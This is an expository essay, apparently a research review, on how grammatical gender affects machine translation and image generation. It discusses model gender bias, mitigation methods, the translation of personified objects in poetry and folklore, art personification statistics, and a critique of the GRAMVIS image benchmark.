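When the English didn't reveal a person's gender but the Italian did, TowerInstruct used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times, while mBART used the masculine 221 times and the feminine 29 times. Both chose the masculine in more than 85 percent of cases, which is close to Llama 2's default in the test with "they". The choice wasn't always consistent. In "you're still dry, you're just being nice", TowerInstruct described the same person with the feminine *asciutta* ("dry") and the masculine *bravo* ("good").

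When the English did reveal the gender, the models made far fewer mistakes than on WinoMT. TowerInstruct used the right gender for women 104 times and the wrong one 8 times, and it never translated a man as a woman. mBART was right about women 88 times and wrong 25 times. Minimal-pair tests therefore overstate how often readers will see the wrong gender, because most real sentences don't contain a pronoun that contradicts a stereotype. The tests measure how a system behaves when the two do conflict, which matters most to people whose gender is unusual for their job.

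Sometimes a pronoun's gender has to be inferred from the context. For *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) assembled 3,950 short English passages, of which GPT-4 generated 3,436 and human annotators wrote the rest. They used Google Translate to produce versions in languages without gendered pronouns, including Turkish, Persian and Finnish, and the annotators corrected the results. Each translated passage mentions a man and a woman and then uses a pronoun that could mean "he" or "she". In one, an uncle is an astronaut, an aunt is a chef, and the pronoun refers to the one who often prepares food in zero gravity, so the English translation should use "he".

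In passages like this, GPT-4 chose the right pronoun 89 percent of the time and Google Translate 55 percent. Google Translate used "he" in 85 percent of its translations. Always using "he" would have been right about 52 percent of the time, so Google Translate made almost no use of the context. GPT-4 clearly used the context, although it got the astronaut wrong.

Other passages did not determine the pronoun, such as "Sally and Adam are rivals" followed by a statement that one of them runs faster. When a stereotype could affect the choice, Google Translate wrote "he" in 75 percent of cases and "she" in 19 percent. GPT-4 wrote "he" in 60 percent and "she" in 22 percent. For both systems, the imbalance was greatest in passages about leadership or traditionally masculine things. It was smallest for traits associated with women, but even then Google Translate used "he" almost three times as often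 as "she".

That experiment used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which already handled most of the passages that needed reasoning, so the leading models of late 2026 probably overlook few pronouns. But GPT-5 still defaulted to the masculine.

### Changing the training

Instruction tuning helped TowerInstruct, but nobody knows which part of the tuning was responsible. Rowe and colleagues found that instruction tuning didn't reliably weaken stereotypes in the models they tested, so the translation examples may have mattered more than the tuning itself.

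Researchers can also train a system on sentences with the genders swapped, so that the training data includes as many female drivers as male ones. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) reports that this made job titles more accurate in French, but that the retrained systems often translated "she" as *il* ("he"). The original data had about three times as many sentences with "he" as with "she", and swapping the genders produced many examples in which "she" was matched with *il*. One translation correctly made the driver a woman, but it also made the hairdresser in the same sentence a woman and the pronoun masculine. WinoMT counts that translation as correct because it checks only the driver.

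Zahraei and Emami retrained mBART to write "one" when the pronoun could refer to either person, as in "Sally and Adam are rivals. One runs faster." The retrained model used a neutral pronoun in 93 percent of the passages likely to prompt a stereotype. It scored 88 percent on the whole test, against 35 percent for GPT-4, but the comparison is hardly fair, because "one" was the correct answer and only mBART had been trained to give it. The retrained model also got worse at ordinary translation. On a general test, its score on a standard measure of overlap with human translations fell from 0.41 to 0.38, and its score on another measure of quality fell in all six languages.

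### Adding instructions to the prompt

Someone who uses a language model for translation can state in the prompt that the librarian is a woman. The small models' trouble with "she" suggests that they might not always use this information, but GPT-4's results suggest that larger models usually would. Stating the gender works only if the user knows it and can read enough of the translation to see that it matters.

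General requests for fairness are less reliable. In *FairTranslate*, Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025) told four open models that they were free of gender bias and friendly to LGBTQA+ people, then had them translate English sentences about jobs into French. The translations were scored by overlap with reference translations. For Llama 3.3, the largest of the four with 70 billion parameters, the instruction lowered the score from 55.9 to 50.4 for sentences about men and from 51.4 to 45.0 for sentences about women. It even lowered the score for sentences with singular "they". In *Did I (she) or I (he) buy this?* (2025), an experiment with product reviews, a prompt asking for less gendered translations reduced the bias but introduced other errors.

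### Offering both forms

A system that can't tell whether the librarian is a man or a woman can give both translations and let the user choose. Google Translate has done this for some sentences since 2018. A later version translates the sentence once, rewrites the gendered words in the other gender, and checks that nothing else has changed.

Offering both a feminine and a masculine translation is the most accurate response to a short sentence about one person. It becomes unwieldy with more people, since two people of unknown gender need four translations and three need eight. It also requires a user to choose between them. A program that sends text to Google Translate gets only one version, and Murillo and colleagues found that these versions still favour the masculine. They found the same bias on the public websites of three other services for Basque, including the Basque government's Itzuli.

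### Neutral wording

The remaining option is to avoid specifying a gender. NLLB-200 did this for the analyst, perhaps by chance, with *L'analista ha consultato la bibliotecaria*. *L'analista* can be a man or a woman, and the verb form, unlike the one OPUS-MT used, doesn't show the subject's gender. Avoiding gender is harder for the librarian, because a neutral Italian version would need a phrase like "the person who works in the library".

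French speakers have invented gender-neutral forms, such as the pronoun *iel*, which combines *il* ("he") and *elle* ("she"), and the job title *infirmier.ière* for a nurse of any gender. In Jourdan and colleagues' test, the reference translations of 806 sentences used forms like these. When simply asked to translate, Llama 3.3 and Mistral-7B never used such forms, and the other two models used them in at most five sentences. When the prompt included an explanation of the forms and a request for fairness, Llama 3.3 used them in 86 sentences and Mistral-7B in two.

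The test is somewhat unfair because about 310 of the 806 sentences contain no pronoun or other sign that the translation should be neutral, and the prompt allowed the new forms only on explicit request. Even without those sentences, Llama 3.3's best result would be about 17 percent. Scores were low partly because the models often misread the English. Gemma 2, the smallest of the four, mostly translated singular "they" with a French plural.

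Translators can sometimes avoid marking gender by using existing words. Spanish *fuerte* ("strong") has the same form for men and women, so a translator can use it for "fit" instead of the gendered *musculoso* or *musculosa*. In *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025) tested whether 21 systems use neutral forms more often when the English doesn't reveal a person's gender. None did so to any meaningful extent in Spanish, Czech or Icelandic when the person was only "I" or "you". When the English used "they" for one person, five systems used neutral forms more often, each in one language. Claude 3.5 showed the largest increase, from 22 to 40 percent in Icelandic, mainly because it wrote both endings of an adjective, as in *huglítil(l)*.

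*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) had language models label the gender in each English sentence as specified or ambiguous before translating it. The models were good at labelling, but they often used gendered forms to translate sentences they had labelled ambiguous.

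## What is lost when a personified object changes gender in translation

When a translator turns German *die Brücke* into Spanish *el puente*, the word for "bridge" changes from feminine to masculine, and normally the reader misses nothing. Deutscher (2011), in *Sex and Syntax*, gives the example of a palm tree, *die Palme*. A German speaker can complain to the neighbours about "her" fungus without meaning anything poetic, because the pronoun only agrees with the noun, so English "it" is the right translation.

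Translation loses meaning when a writer has personified a thing as a man or a woman according to its noun's gender, and the noun in the other language has a different gender or none. Translators of poetry and scripture have struggled with this problem for more than a thousand years.

### Heine's spruce and palm

In a short poem by Heinrich Heine, a spruce stands alone on a bare northern height, asleep under ice and snow. It dreams of a palm that grieves, also alone, on a burning cliff in the East. In German the spruce is masculine (*ein Fichtenbaum*) and the palm is feminine (*eine Palme*), so a masculine tree dreams of a feminine one.

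Heine seems to have given the two trees different genders deliberately. In *О некоторых переводах стихотворения Г. Гейне «Ein Fichtenbaum steht einsam»*, a thesis on Russian versions of the poem, Kelemen (2018) points out that the usual German word for a spruce is *Fichte*. It is feminine, like most German names for trees, and would have given him two feminine trees. The poem also belongs to a cycle about a love affair that begins happily and ends badly, so it is natural to read the trees as separated lovers.

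In Russian, the words for palm (*pal'ma*), spruce (*el'*) and pine (*sosna*) are all feminine. Lermontov chose *sosna* in *The pine tree*, so his northern tree is *ona*, "she". Kelemen finds that the love theme recedes in his version and loneliness takes its place. She doubts that he overlooked the problem, since loneliness is a theme of his other poems and probably drew him to this one.

Two other Russian poets, Tyutchev and Fet, kept the couple by turning the tree into a cedar, *kedr*, which is masculine. Kelemen's own word-for-word Russian version uses the botanically correct *el'*, which makes the spruce "she".

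English nouns have no gender, but a translator of Heine's poem still has to choose pronouns for the trees. The Victorian poet James Thomson wrote "it" for the spruce, while the American poet Emma Lazarus wrote "he" for the spruce and "her" for the palm. Deutscher thinks that Thomson's version misses what may be the key to the poem. Lazarus's version keeps it but sounds a little arch, because English speakers don't normally call trees "he" and "she". German speakers do, so her pronouns are more conspicuous than Heine's.

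The genders also matter to a different reading. Deutscher describes a tradition of Jewish love poems to Jerusalem, which always personify the city as a distant, beloved woman. Heine, who was Jewish by birth, revered one of the poets in that tradition, and his palm may stand for the deserted city in the Judaean hills. Readers of Thomson's or Lermontov's translation have less reason to connect the palm with Jerusalem.

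Deutscher's further claim that nobody can understand the poem without knowing the genders of the two trees seems too strong. Every version keeps two lonely figures too far apart to meet, and Deutscher himself says Thomson's is among the most quoted in English. Losing the genders obscures one explanation of why the first tree longs for the second.

How much is lost depends on the pair of languages. In Spanish, *el pino* ("the pine") is masculine and *la palmera* ("the palm") is feminine, as Heine wanted, so a translator could preserve the couple without noticing the problem. In French, *le pin* and *le palmier* are both masculine, so a literal translation loses the contrast.

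### Death, Sin and My Sister Life

The linguist Roman Jakobson collected similar cases in his 1959 essay *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation*. The Russian painter Repin couldn't understand why German artists had depicted Sin as a woman. "Sin" is feminine in German (*die Sünde*) but masculine in Russian (*grex*). A Russian child reading German tales in translation was astonished to find Death pictured as an old man. The Russian word for death (*smert'*) is feminine, so the child had assumed that Death was a woman.

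A change of gender can affect more than a pronoun. In the Grimms' tale "Godfather Death", Death is godfather to a poor man's child. The word for death is masculine in German but feminine in Russian. A Russian translator can make Death a godmother, which changes the character, or keep the godfather and give readers a mismatch between noun and character that the German doesn't have.

Boris Pasternak called a book of poems *My Sister Life*, a natural title in Russian, where "life" (*žizn'*) is feminine. The Czech word, *život*, is masculine, and Jakobson reports that the title drove the Czech translator, Josef Hora, to despair. Calling life a brother would fit the grammar but lose Pasternak's image of life as a sister.

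The oldest of Jakobson's examples dates from the early 860s, when Constantine the Philosopher, later Saint Cyril, translated the Gospels into Slavonic. The Greek words for "river" and "star" are masculine, and the Slavonic ones are feminine. According to a modern commentator whom Jakobson cites, the change of gender obscured a symbolic link between rivers and demons in one verse of Matthew and between stars and angels in another. Constantine discussed the mismatch in his preface and decided that a translator should attend to the sense rather than the words.

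Jakobson partly agrees with him. He argues that any language can express any factual information, if necessary by adding words. English can say "two brothers", for instance, where Old Russian had a special form for exactly two. A Russian translator can likewise write that Death was an old man. But Jakobson thinks that in jokes, dreams, magic and above all poetry, the grammar itself carries meaning, and that a translator of poetry can only recreate the effect by other means. Tyutchev did this with his cedar. *Of trees and gender (and cabbages and kings)* (Powelstock, 2007), a message to an email list for Slavic scholars, quotes a colleague who remembered Jakobson praising the cedar in lectures in the late 1960s.

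These are a translator's main options:

| Option | Example | What the translator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the noun and accept its new gender | Lermontov's pine | The contrast between a man and a woman |
| Find another noun with the right gender | Tyutchev's cedar | The exact thing named |
| Use "he" and "she" where readers expect "it" | Lazarus's trees | An ordinary tone |
| Use "it" | Thomson's trees | Any sign of the characters' gender |
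| State the gender in an added word | "Old Man Death" | The lightness of leaving it to grammar |
| Change the role to fit the noun | "My Brother Life" | The original relationship |
| Explain the gender in a note | A footnote on *Fichtenbaum* | The immediate effect on the reader |

The right choice depends on the role of gender in the text. Changing the spruce to a cedar hardly matters in Heine's poem, where almost any conifer could dream of the palm, but a change of species would matter in a poem about forestry.

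### Personification in European art

Jakobson's examples are anecdotes, apart from one test at the Moscow Psychological Institute in 1915. Russians asked to personify the days of the week consistently made Monday, Tuesday and Thursday male and Wednesday, Friday and Saturday female, matching the nouns' grammatical genders. Jakobson says they didn't realise why, but gives no figures.

In *Grammar in art*, Segel and Boroditsky (2011) looked for the pattern in a much larger set of cases. They searched ARTstor, a digital library with more than a million images, for works made since 1200 with the keyword "personification" or "allegory". They kept those from Italy, France, Germany and Spain and removed duplicates and unclear cases. Someone who didn't know the nouns' genders then recorded whether each figure was a man or a woman. After leaving out neuter nouns, they had 765 personifications of 243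 ideas, such as love, justice, time and fame.

| | Feminine noun | Masculine noun |
|---|---|---|
| Personified as a woman | 454 | 94 |
| Personified as a man | 74 | 143 |

The figure's gender matched the noun's in 597 of the 765 cases, or 78 percent. This overstates the link between them, because most of the nouns were feminine and most of the figures were women. An artist who painted every idea as a woman would have matched the grammar 69 percent of the time. Comparing masculine and feminine nouns is more informative: artists depicted 60 percent of the masculine nouns as men, compared with 14 percent of the feminine ones.

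The ideas themselves might explain some of this, if people tend to imagine love as a woman and time as an old man whatever language they speak. Segel and Boroditsky therefore looked separately at ideas that had both masculine and feminine nouns in their sample. In these 217 cases, the genders still matched 71 percent of the time, so the ideas alone don't explain the pattern.

Artists also copy one another, so a painter who shows Justice as a woman may be following earlier paintings rather than the noun's gender. But the figure's gender matched the noun's in 75 percent of cases even for less common subjects, such as geometry, necessity and silence, where there was less to copy. The results are less convincing for individual languages. Italian and French artists matched the noun's gender in 82 and 80 percent of cases, German artists in 62 percent and Spanish artists in 54 percent, though there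 were only 24 Spanish cases. Italian and French, which supplied five sixths of the data, inherited many of their nouns and genders from Latin, and their artists shared much of the same tradition.

Segel and Boroditsky acknowledge that a correlation like this can't show whether grammar shaped the tradition or the tradition shaped the language. Artists also don't always follow grammar. Alfred Kubin, who was born in the Czech lands and studied in Austria, drew Death as a woman. The word for death is feminine in Czech and masculine in German, but Kubin had also lost his mother at ten and later his fiancée.

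### Why personified ideas differ from ordinary objects

Most experiments on descriptions of ordinary objects found little or no effect of grammatical gender. This is compatible with the pattern in art, because an artist painting Death as a person usually has to choose between a man and a woman, while someone describing a bridge does not. Death has no sex, so the artist can follow the noun's gender, and an artist who spends months on a painting has time to do so deliberately.

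A German writer has even less freedom, because the pronoun for *der Tod* is *er* and a woman of that name would need explaining.

Mahajan and Durgin cite research from 1980 in which English writers personified the sun as masculine and the moon as feminine, matching the nouns' genders in Latin, French and Spanish. But when people in another study rated English words from very feminine to very masculine, they rated "sun" slightly more feminine than "moon". The male sun and female moon seem to be a literary convention that English speakers can use without thinking of the sun as masculine.

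Researchers asked 61 German speakers whether they would portray various things as a man or a woman, on a scale from 1 (clearly a woman) to 4 (clearly a man). Ideas that artists and writers often personify, such as death, averaged 1.53 if the noun was feminine and 3.18 if it was masculine. For everyday objects, the averages were 2.73 and 2.91, and the difference wasn't statistically reliable. The choice of ideas partly explains this contrast, because the researchers picked ones whose usual image matched the noun's gender. But the results for objects show that German speakers don't automatically imagine an object as a woman because its noun is feminine, even when asked to portray it as a person.

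The researchers also used a speeded task to find out whether the grammar or the familiar image was responsible. Participants sorted names as male or female and other words by colour, using the same two keys for both. If *Tod* makes people think of a man, they should make fewer mistakes when its colour belongs to the "male" key. Participants were about 4 percentage points more accurate with the matching key when the idea's familiar image matched the noun's gender. There was no reliable effect for ideas whose image conflicted with the gender, such as spring (*der Frühling*), which is masculine but which Germans tend to picture as a woman.

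In *Gender congruency from a neutral point of view* (2018), the same psychologists, Bender, Beller and Klauer, then ran the task with neuter nouns. Words with male or female connotations produced just as strong an effect when they were neuter, and the effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for those connotations. Grammatical gender therefore can't be the only cause, and may not be a direct cause.

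Grammar could still have started the process. If German artists and storytellers made Death a man because the noun is masculine, later Germans would think of Death as a man because they grew up with the stories. This would explain why the effect is clear for Death but weak for forks, since there are few stories about forks. It would also explain Repin's confusion, because a painter brought up on Russian images would expect Sin to be a man whether or not he thought about grammar.

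The study *feminine fox not so feminine box*, which tested 4,621 Czech and English speakers, found that apart from nouns for people, grammatical gender had its most reliable effects with nouns for animals.

### How a translation system chooses a pronoun for an object

A translation system needs grammatical gender even for objects that nobody has personified. *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production* (2023) explains that a system can't translate English "it" into Spanish correctly without knowing what "it" refers to. German and French pose the same problem. In "The key is old. It still works", "it" becomes *er* in German, because *Schlüssel* is masculine, and *elle* in French, because *clé* is feminine. The system has to find the noun that "it" refers to and choose a pronoun that agrees with its own translation of that noun.

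Researchers test this with pairs of candidate translations. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) uses English passages with French versions of the first sentence. In one item, "river" is translated as the feminine *rivière*, so the next sentence should refer to it as *la*, while in a companion item it is translated as the masculine *fleuve*, so the pronoun should be *le*. As the title indicates, models do better on such context-dependent translation when they reason in writing before they answer.

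Similar tests exist for English and German. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) tested language models on ambiguous pronouns from film subtitles, each referring to a noun one to five sentences earlier.

Giving a system more text doesn't guarantee that it will translate pronouns better. *A Case Study on Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation with Multi-Task Learning* (2024) trained small systems to translate from German into English with or without neighbouring sentences. On news articles, the best system with context scored 40.99 for pronouns, only 0.82 points more than a system that saw one sentence at a time. On speeches from the European Parliament, the gain was 0.05 points. These systems are much weaker than current language models, which routinely read whole documents.

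### Where agreement gives the wrong result

All these tests treat a pronoun as correct if it agrees with the noun or matches a reference translation. That standard is right for a key or a river in ordinary prose, but when the object is personified, making the pronoun agree with the noun can destroy the meaning.

Suppose a system translates Lazarus's version of the poem into Russian and has already written *sosna* for "pine-tree". In the line where "he" dreams of a palm, the grammatical pronoun is *ona*, "she", so the pine is no longer male. If the system writes *on*, "he", the pine stays male, but a Russian reader will look for some other masculine noun for the pronoun to refer to. The only good solution is to go back and replace the pine with a cedar, which is masculine in Russian. In the test with *rivière* and *fleuve*, the noun comes first and determines the pronoun. A literary translator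 may have to do the reverse and choose *fleuve* because the river is personified as a man.

A system that translates from left to right without planning can't easily do this, because it has already chosen the noun by the time it reaches the pronoun. A model that reasons before it answers could in principle notice the couple and look for a tree whose name is masculine.

Translation from German into English poses a different difficulty, because German uses *er* for both Heine's spruce and a table, while English should use "he" for a character and "it" for a piece of furniture. The system has to infer from the rest of the text, such as the references to dreaming and grieving, that the tree is personified.

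People don't find that judgment straightforward either. For *Living Machines* (2020), annotators marked whether nineteenth-century sentences presented machines as alive. They disagreed so often on a first batch that some of them had to write guidelines. These counted a machine as animate if the text gave it feelings, a soul, human skills or other traits of living things. The annotators recorded separately whether the machine seemed human.

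English source texts may offer few clues to a character's gender, particularly if a language model wrote them. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) found that 57 percent of about 23,800 animal stories by six models either gave the main character no gender or used a neutral pronoun such as "it". A French translator of such a story would have to give the fox or the mouse a grammatical gender, which might suggest that the character is male or female when the English did not.

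No published study appears to have tested whether machine translation preserves the gender of personified objects. Among the nearest work, Dawkins and colleagues used literary-style dialogue, but their characters were people. *GRUFF* (2026) tests whether language models keep using the right German pronoun when unrelated sentences intervene, but it does not involve translation. The guidelines by Rescigno and colleagues leave inanimate nouns out of the evaluation of bias, so they would exclude Death the godfather even though he has a gender in the story.

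Mihaylov and Shtedritski's suggestion that machine translation might lose meaning is plausible for personification, but nobody knows how often this happens. Researchers would need to test it with new stories rather than Heine's poem, because the poem's famous translations are probably in a model's training data and the model could reproduce Tyutchev's cedar from memory.

Deutscher notes that the spoon is masculine in German (*der Löffel*) and feminine in Spanish (*la cuchara*), while the fork is feminine in German (*die Gabel*) and masculine in Spanish (*el tenedor*). In a German story where a spoon proposes to a fork, the spoon is the man and the fork is the woman. A Spanish translation that follows the grammar reverses these roles, so the woman proposes. Researchers could test translations of such stories by asking Spanish readers which character is the man. For comparison, they could pair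 each story with a plain passage about the same cutlery in a drawer, where following Spanish grammar is correct.

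## How a noun's grammatical gender affects pictures of people

Image generators, which turn a written prompt into a picture, make it possible to test whether a noun's grammatical gender affects the gender of the person depicted. A story can leave a character's gender unclear for pages, but a picture of a guard at work, for example, will usually show a man or a woman.

### Fixed-gender nouns as a test

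Most nouns for people can't show whether grammatical gender itself affects a picture, because their grammatical gender matches the gender of the person they describe. If the French noun *une enseignante* ("a female teacher") produces a picture of a woman, the picture simply matches the word's meaning. Fixed-gender nouns such as *une sentinelle* ("a guard") are more useful because they keep the same grammatical gender whether the person is a man or a woman. *GeNRe* (2025) adds collective nouns such as *la police*, whose grammatical gender is unrelated to the gender of the officers.

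An image generator learns from captioned pictures. *Une* often appears in captions for pictures of women, as in *une actrice* or *une danseuse*, so the generator could associate feminine forms with women and apply that association to *une sentinelle*.

To test for this, Saeed and colleagues built GRAMVIS, a benchmark of 200 nouns, 40 each in French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish. The 111 feminine nouns name concepts that people associate with men, and the 89 masculine nouns name concepts that people associate with women, such as German *der Wildfang* ("tomboy"). The stereotype alone therefore can't explain a picture that matches the noun's grammatical gender. Most of the candidate nouns came from language models, and the researchers kept a noun if at least three of five annotators thought its stereotype contradicted its grammatical gender.

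The researchers put each noun into four prompts, such as one for a photo of a single guard at work. In April 2025 they gave the prompts to three image generators, DALL-E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux 1.1 Pro, in the noun's own language and in English and Chinese translation. They generated four pictures per prompt, for a total of 28,800. Three models that can answer questions about pictures then labelled each person as male, female or neither, and a label counted only if at least two models gave it.

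### Results by language and generator

For masculine nouns, 73 percent of the people in the pictures were men, compared with 22 percent for the same concepts in English. For feminine nouns, 38 percent were women, compared with about 35 percent in English. The 35 percent is an average of the paper's detailed results, and it matches the increase of 3 percentage points given in the main text. The abstract wrongly gives the English figure as 28 percent.

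The table shows the change from English in percentage points. The first three columns of figures are for men in pictures of masculine nouns, and the last three are for women in pictures of feminine nouns.

| Language | Men, Flux | Men, Ideogram | Men, DALL-E 3 | Women, Flux | Women, Ideogram | Women, DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | +64.9 | +51.7 | +36.9 | +37.7 | +5.8 | −1.5 |
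| German | +64.5 | +70.2 | +41.7 | +24.2 | +14.6 | −28.1 |
| Italian | +72.2 | +48.4 | +22.6 | −9.7 | +14.7 | −9.6 |
| Russian | +64.5 | +37.4 | +20.2 | −8.7 | 0.0 | −24.6 |
| Spanish | +75.5 | +60.7 | +33.9 | +23.4 | +12.7 | −6.1 |

All 15 changes for masculine nouns were statistically significant, but only seven of the changes for feminine nouns were. In three of those seven (Flux in Italian, and DALL-E 3 in German and Russian), the model drew fewer women rather than more for feminine nouns than for their English translations.

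Saeed and colleagues conclude that the effects are stronger in languages with more training data, among which they include French, German and Spanish. The evidence for this is weak. Russian does have the smallest masculine effects, but Flux had a larger masculine effect in Italian than in French or German.

DALL-E 3 was the least typical of the three generators. In English, it drew men in 40 percent of pictures for concepts associated with women and 51 percent for concepts associated with men, so it hardly followed the stereotypes. For Flux, the figures were 14 and 78 percent. In the gendered languages, DALL-E 3 drew mostly men whatever the noun's gender.

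One possible reason is that ChatGPT rewrote the researchers' prompts before DALL-E 3 received them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists this rewriting among its safety measures, and Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?* gives more diverse images as one of the aims. A developer's forum post, *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, quotes documentation saying that users couldn't turn the rewriting off. ChatGPT may therefore have specified the person's gender in the rewritten prompt, and it may have balanced men and women more evenly in English. Nobody can now rerun this part of the experiment because OpenAI has shut down the model, according to its *DALL·E 3* page.

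### How much of the change is due to grammar

The comparison with English probably exaggerates the effect of grammar. These are the average percentages of men:

| Nouns | English | Chinese | Gendered language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine (concepts associated with women) | 23 | 32 | 74 |
| Feminine (concepts associated with men) | 65 | 80 | 62 |

Most of the reported pattern could arise without any influence from the noun's gender. Suppose a generator could not process the French or Russian noun at all and drew a man 68 percent of the time. The share of men would rise from 23 percent in English to 68 percent for masculine nouns, but only from 65 to 68 percent for feminine nouns. Saeed and colleagues chose nouns whose grammatical gender contradicts the stereotype, so a generator that stops reproducing the stereotype will seem to follow the grammar.

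This explanation can't account for everything. In the gendered languages, the generators drew men 12 percentage points more often for masculine nouns than for feminine ones, even though stereotypes alone would produce the opposite pattern. The difference due to grammatical gender is probably between 12 and 54 points. The lower figure assumes that stereotypes have no influence in these languages, and the higher one assumes that they are as strong as in English, where they produce a gap of 42 points in the other direction.

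To narrow this range, researchers would need to know how reliably the generators matched the nouns to their meanings. The generators may have done this less reliably than with the English words. The share of images labelled "neither" was 5.1 percent across the gendered languages (8.9 percent in Italian) but 0.4 percent in English. Saeed and colleagues left these images out of their main results. Including them lowers the share of men for masculine nouns from 74 to 69 percent and the share of women for feminine nouns from 38 to 36 percent, so the omission itself matters little.

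### Other clues in the prompts

Other words in the prompts also varied with gender. The French prompt for a guard at work has *une seule sentinelle engagée au travail*, with a feminine article, adjective and participle, while the masculine version has *un seul* and *engagé*. Grammar requires this agreement, but it means the experiment can't show whether the generator is responding to the noun itself or to endings that are often used to describe women. One of the German prompts also has *ihre Aufgabe* ("her task") for feminine nouns and *seine Aufgabe* ("his task") for masculine ones. ChatGPT could easily have carried that pronoun into an English prompt for DALL-E 3.

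Three of the four feminine prompts in French, Italian, Russian and Spanish also use a masculine word for the person. In the French version, *une sentinelle* is *représentée par un humain* ("represented by a human"), and another prompt is for a portrait of *un individu* ("an individual"). The masculine prompts have no such conflict, which could be one reason masculine nouns had the larger effect.

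Even in English, the choice of neutral phrase can greatly change how often an image generator draws men. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave two newer generators four neutral phrases, 400 times each. GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 99 percent of pictures for "a human being", 92 percent for "an individual", 64 percent for "a person" and 27.5 percent for "someone". Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew mostly women for all four. Because phrases that should mean nearly the same thing can produce such different pictures, any comparison between languages depends on how the translator renders "human" or "individual".

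### Problems with the nouns

Several nouns on the list don't have a fixed gender. Spanish *la boxeadora* means a female boxer and has a masculine counterpart, *el boxeador*. *El modelo* usually means a male model and *la modelo* a female one, so a picture of a man is correct for *el modelo*. The French list includes *un starlette* and *un grisette*, but both nouns are feminine, and the masculine article might suggest that the person is a man.

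These mistakes affect one of the main replies to critics. Saeed and colleagues looked at occupations separately to show that the results don't just reflect different kinds of concept. They highlight a 94-percentage-point increase in the share of men for masculine Spanish nouns, apparently from Flux, which drew no men for the English versions. The percentages in that row all fit a total of 32 images, or two nouns. The most likely two on the list are *modelo* and *modelaje* ("modelling").

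Other nouns changed meaning in translation. English "a gossip" is a person, but French *un commérage* is a piece of gossip. *Un rat* is on the list in the sense of "sweetheart", though an image generator is more likely to draw the animal. In these cases, the noun's gender is not the only reason the French and English pictures differ.

### The masculine as the general form

Another possible reason masculine nouns have a stronger effect is the generic masculine, the use of masculine nouns in a gender-neutral sense. Because masculine forms are the usual way to write about people in these languages, an image generator might draw a man by default. This default would add to the effect of a masculine noun and offset that of a feminine one.

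If the two influences add up, and the stereotypes are as strong as in English, the results imply a shift of 24 points towards men for every noun, plus 27 points in the direction of the noun's gender. These add up to the 51-point increase in men for masculine nouns, and nearly cancel for feminine nouns, leaving the 3-point increase in women. With Chinese as the baseline, the general shift is only 12 points, while the effect of the noun's gender is about the same, at 30. Saeed and colleagues suggest that developers have worked harder to reduce bias in English, which would make the English baseline unusually balanced, but they say they can't prove this with their data.

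Generic masculines are common in the text that models write. In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2025) gave six language models 10,000 everyday French prompts that contained no generic masculines. The models used them in about 28 percent of all answers and in roughly 70 to 75 percent of the answers that mentioned people. When the prompts did contain generic masculines, the share of all answers that used them rose to 79 percent, partly because answers tend to repeat words from the question. In the first experiment, generic masculines made up 54 to 59 percent of the models' nouns for people, compared with 61 to 65 percent in two collections of human writing, so the models seem to have picked up ordinary French usage.

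Human readers often take the generic masculine to mean men. Doyen and Todirascu describe a 2008 experiment by Gygax and others in which English speakers followed stereotypes and imagined beauticians as women and politicians as men. French and German speakers who read masculine plurals tended to imagine men even for beauticians. The GRAMVIS pictures show a similar contrast between English and the gendered languages. But neither text study shows how an image generator interprets a masculine noun.

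Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert tested this more directly in *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025). They had DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 draw groups of people in 50 technical and 20 social or educational jobs. The prompts used the German generic masculine (*Geologen*), the masculine and feminine forms together (*Geologen und Geologinnen*) or English ("geologists"). The table gives the percentage of women in the images.

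| Generator | Jobs | Generic masculine | Both forms | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | Technical | 28 | 37 | 28 |
| DALL-E 3 | Social and educational | 47 | 46 | 53 |
| FLUX.1 | Technical | 17 | 47 | 26 |
| FLUX.1 | Social and educational | 40 | 69 | 64 |

The generic masculine made the greatest difference with FLUX.1 in social and educational jobs, where it lowered the share of women by 24 percentage points compared with English. Masculine nouns in GRAMVIS also stand for concepts associated with women, which leaves plenty of room for the share of men to rise, so the effect may be the same as with ordinary job titles. With DALL-E 3, the generic masculine made little difference. However, the figures for social and educational jobs come from only 20 pictures per wording, and people in the same picture aren't independent observations.

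### Occupations in nine languages

Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, ran a much larger study, with 150 occupations, 20 adjectives, nine languages, five generators and more than 1.8 million images. They found bias in every language but no clear link between the strength of the bias and the language's use of grammatical gender. Prompts in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese also produced strong bias, and one generator was considerably more biased in Spanish than in French.

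This seems to contradict GRAMVIS, but the two studies measured different things. Friedrich and colleagues used the mean absolute deviation, where $P(x)$ is the share of men in the pictures for prompt $x$ and $X$ is the set of prompts:

$$\text{MAD}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\left|P(x)-0.5\right|$$

If an image generator draws 10 percent of nurses and 60 percent of mechanics as men, the deviations from an even split are 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.25. If the generic masculine adds 30 points to both shares, they become 40 and 90 percent. The deviations are then 0.1 and 0.4, and the average is still 0.25. The generic masculine could therefore raise the share of men in every occupation without changing a language's score.

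In an appendix, Friedrich and colleagues also counted the occupations for which two of the generators drew more women than men. These occupations were mostly a minority in every language, including English. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that four generations of Stable Diffusion drew men in 76 percent of 8,000 pictures of people at work, and in 58 percent of the pictures for historically female occupations. Generators can therefore favour men without grammatical gender, though the generic masculine may strengthen the tendency. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) found that one generator, Playground v2.5, drew about 70 percent men for English job titles and over 80 percent for German masculine ones.

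When Friedrich and colleagues prompted image generators with explicitly feminine job titles, such as German *Studentin* ("female student"), almost all the pictures showed women. The generators evidently respond to feminine forms, at least when the form means that the person is female.

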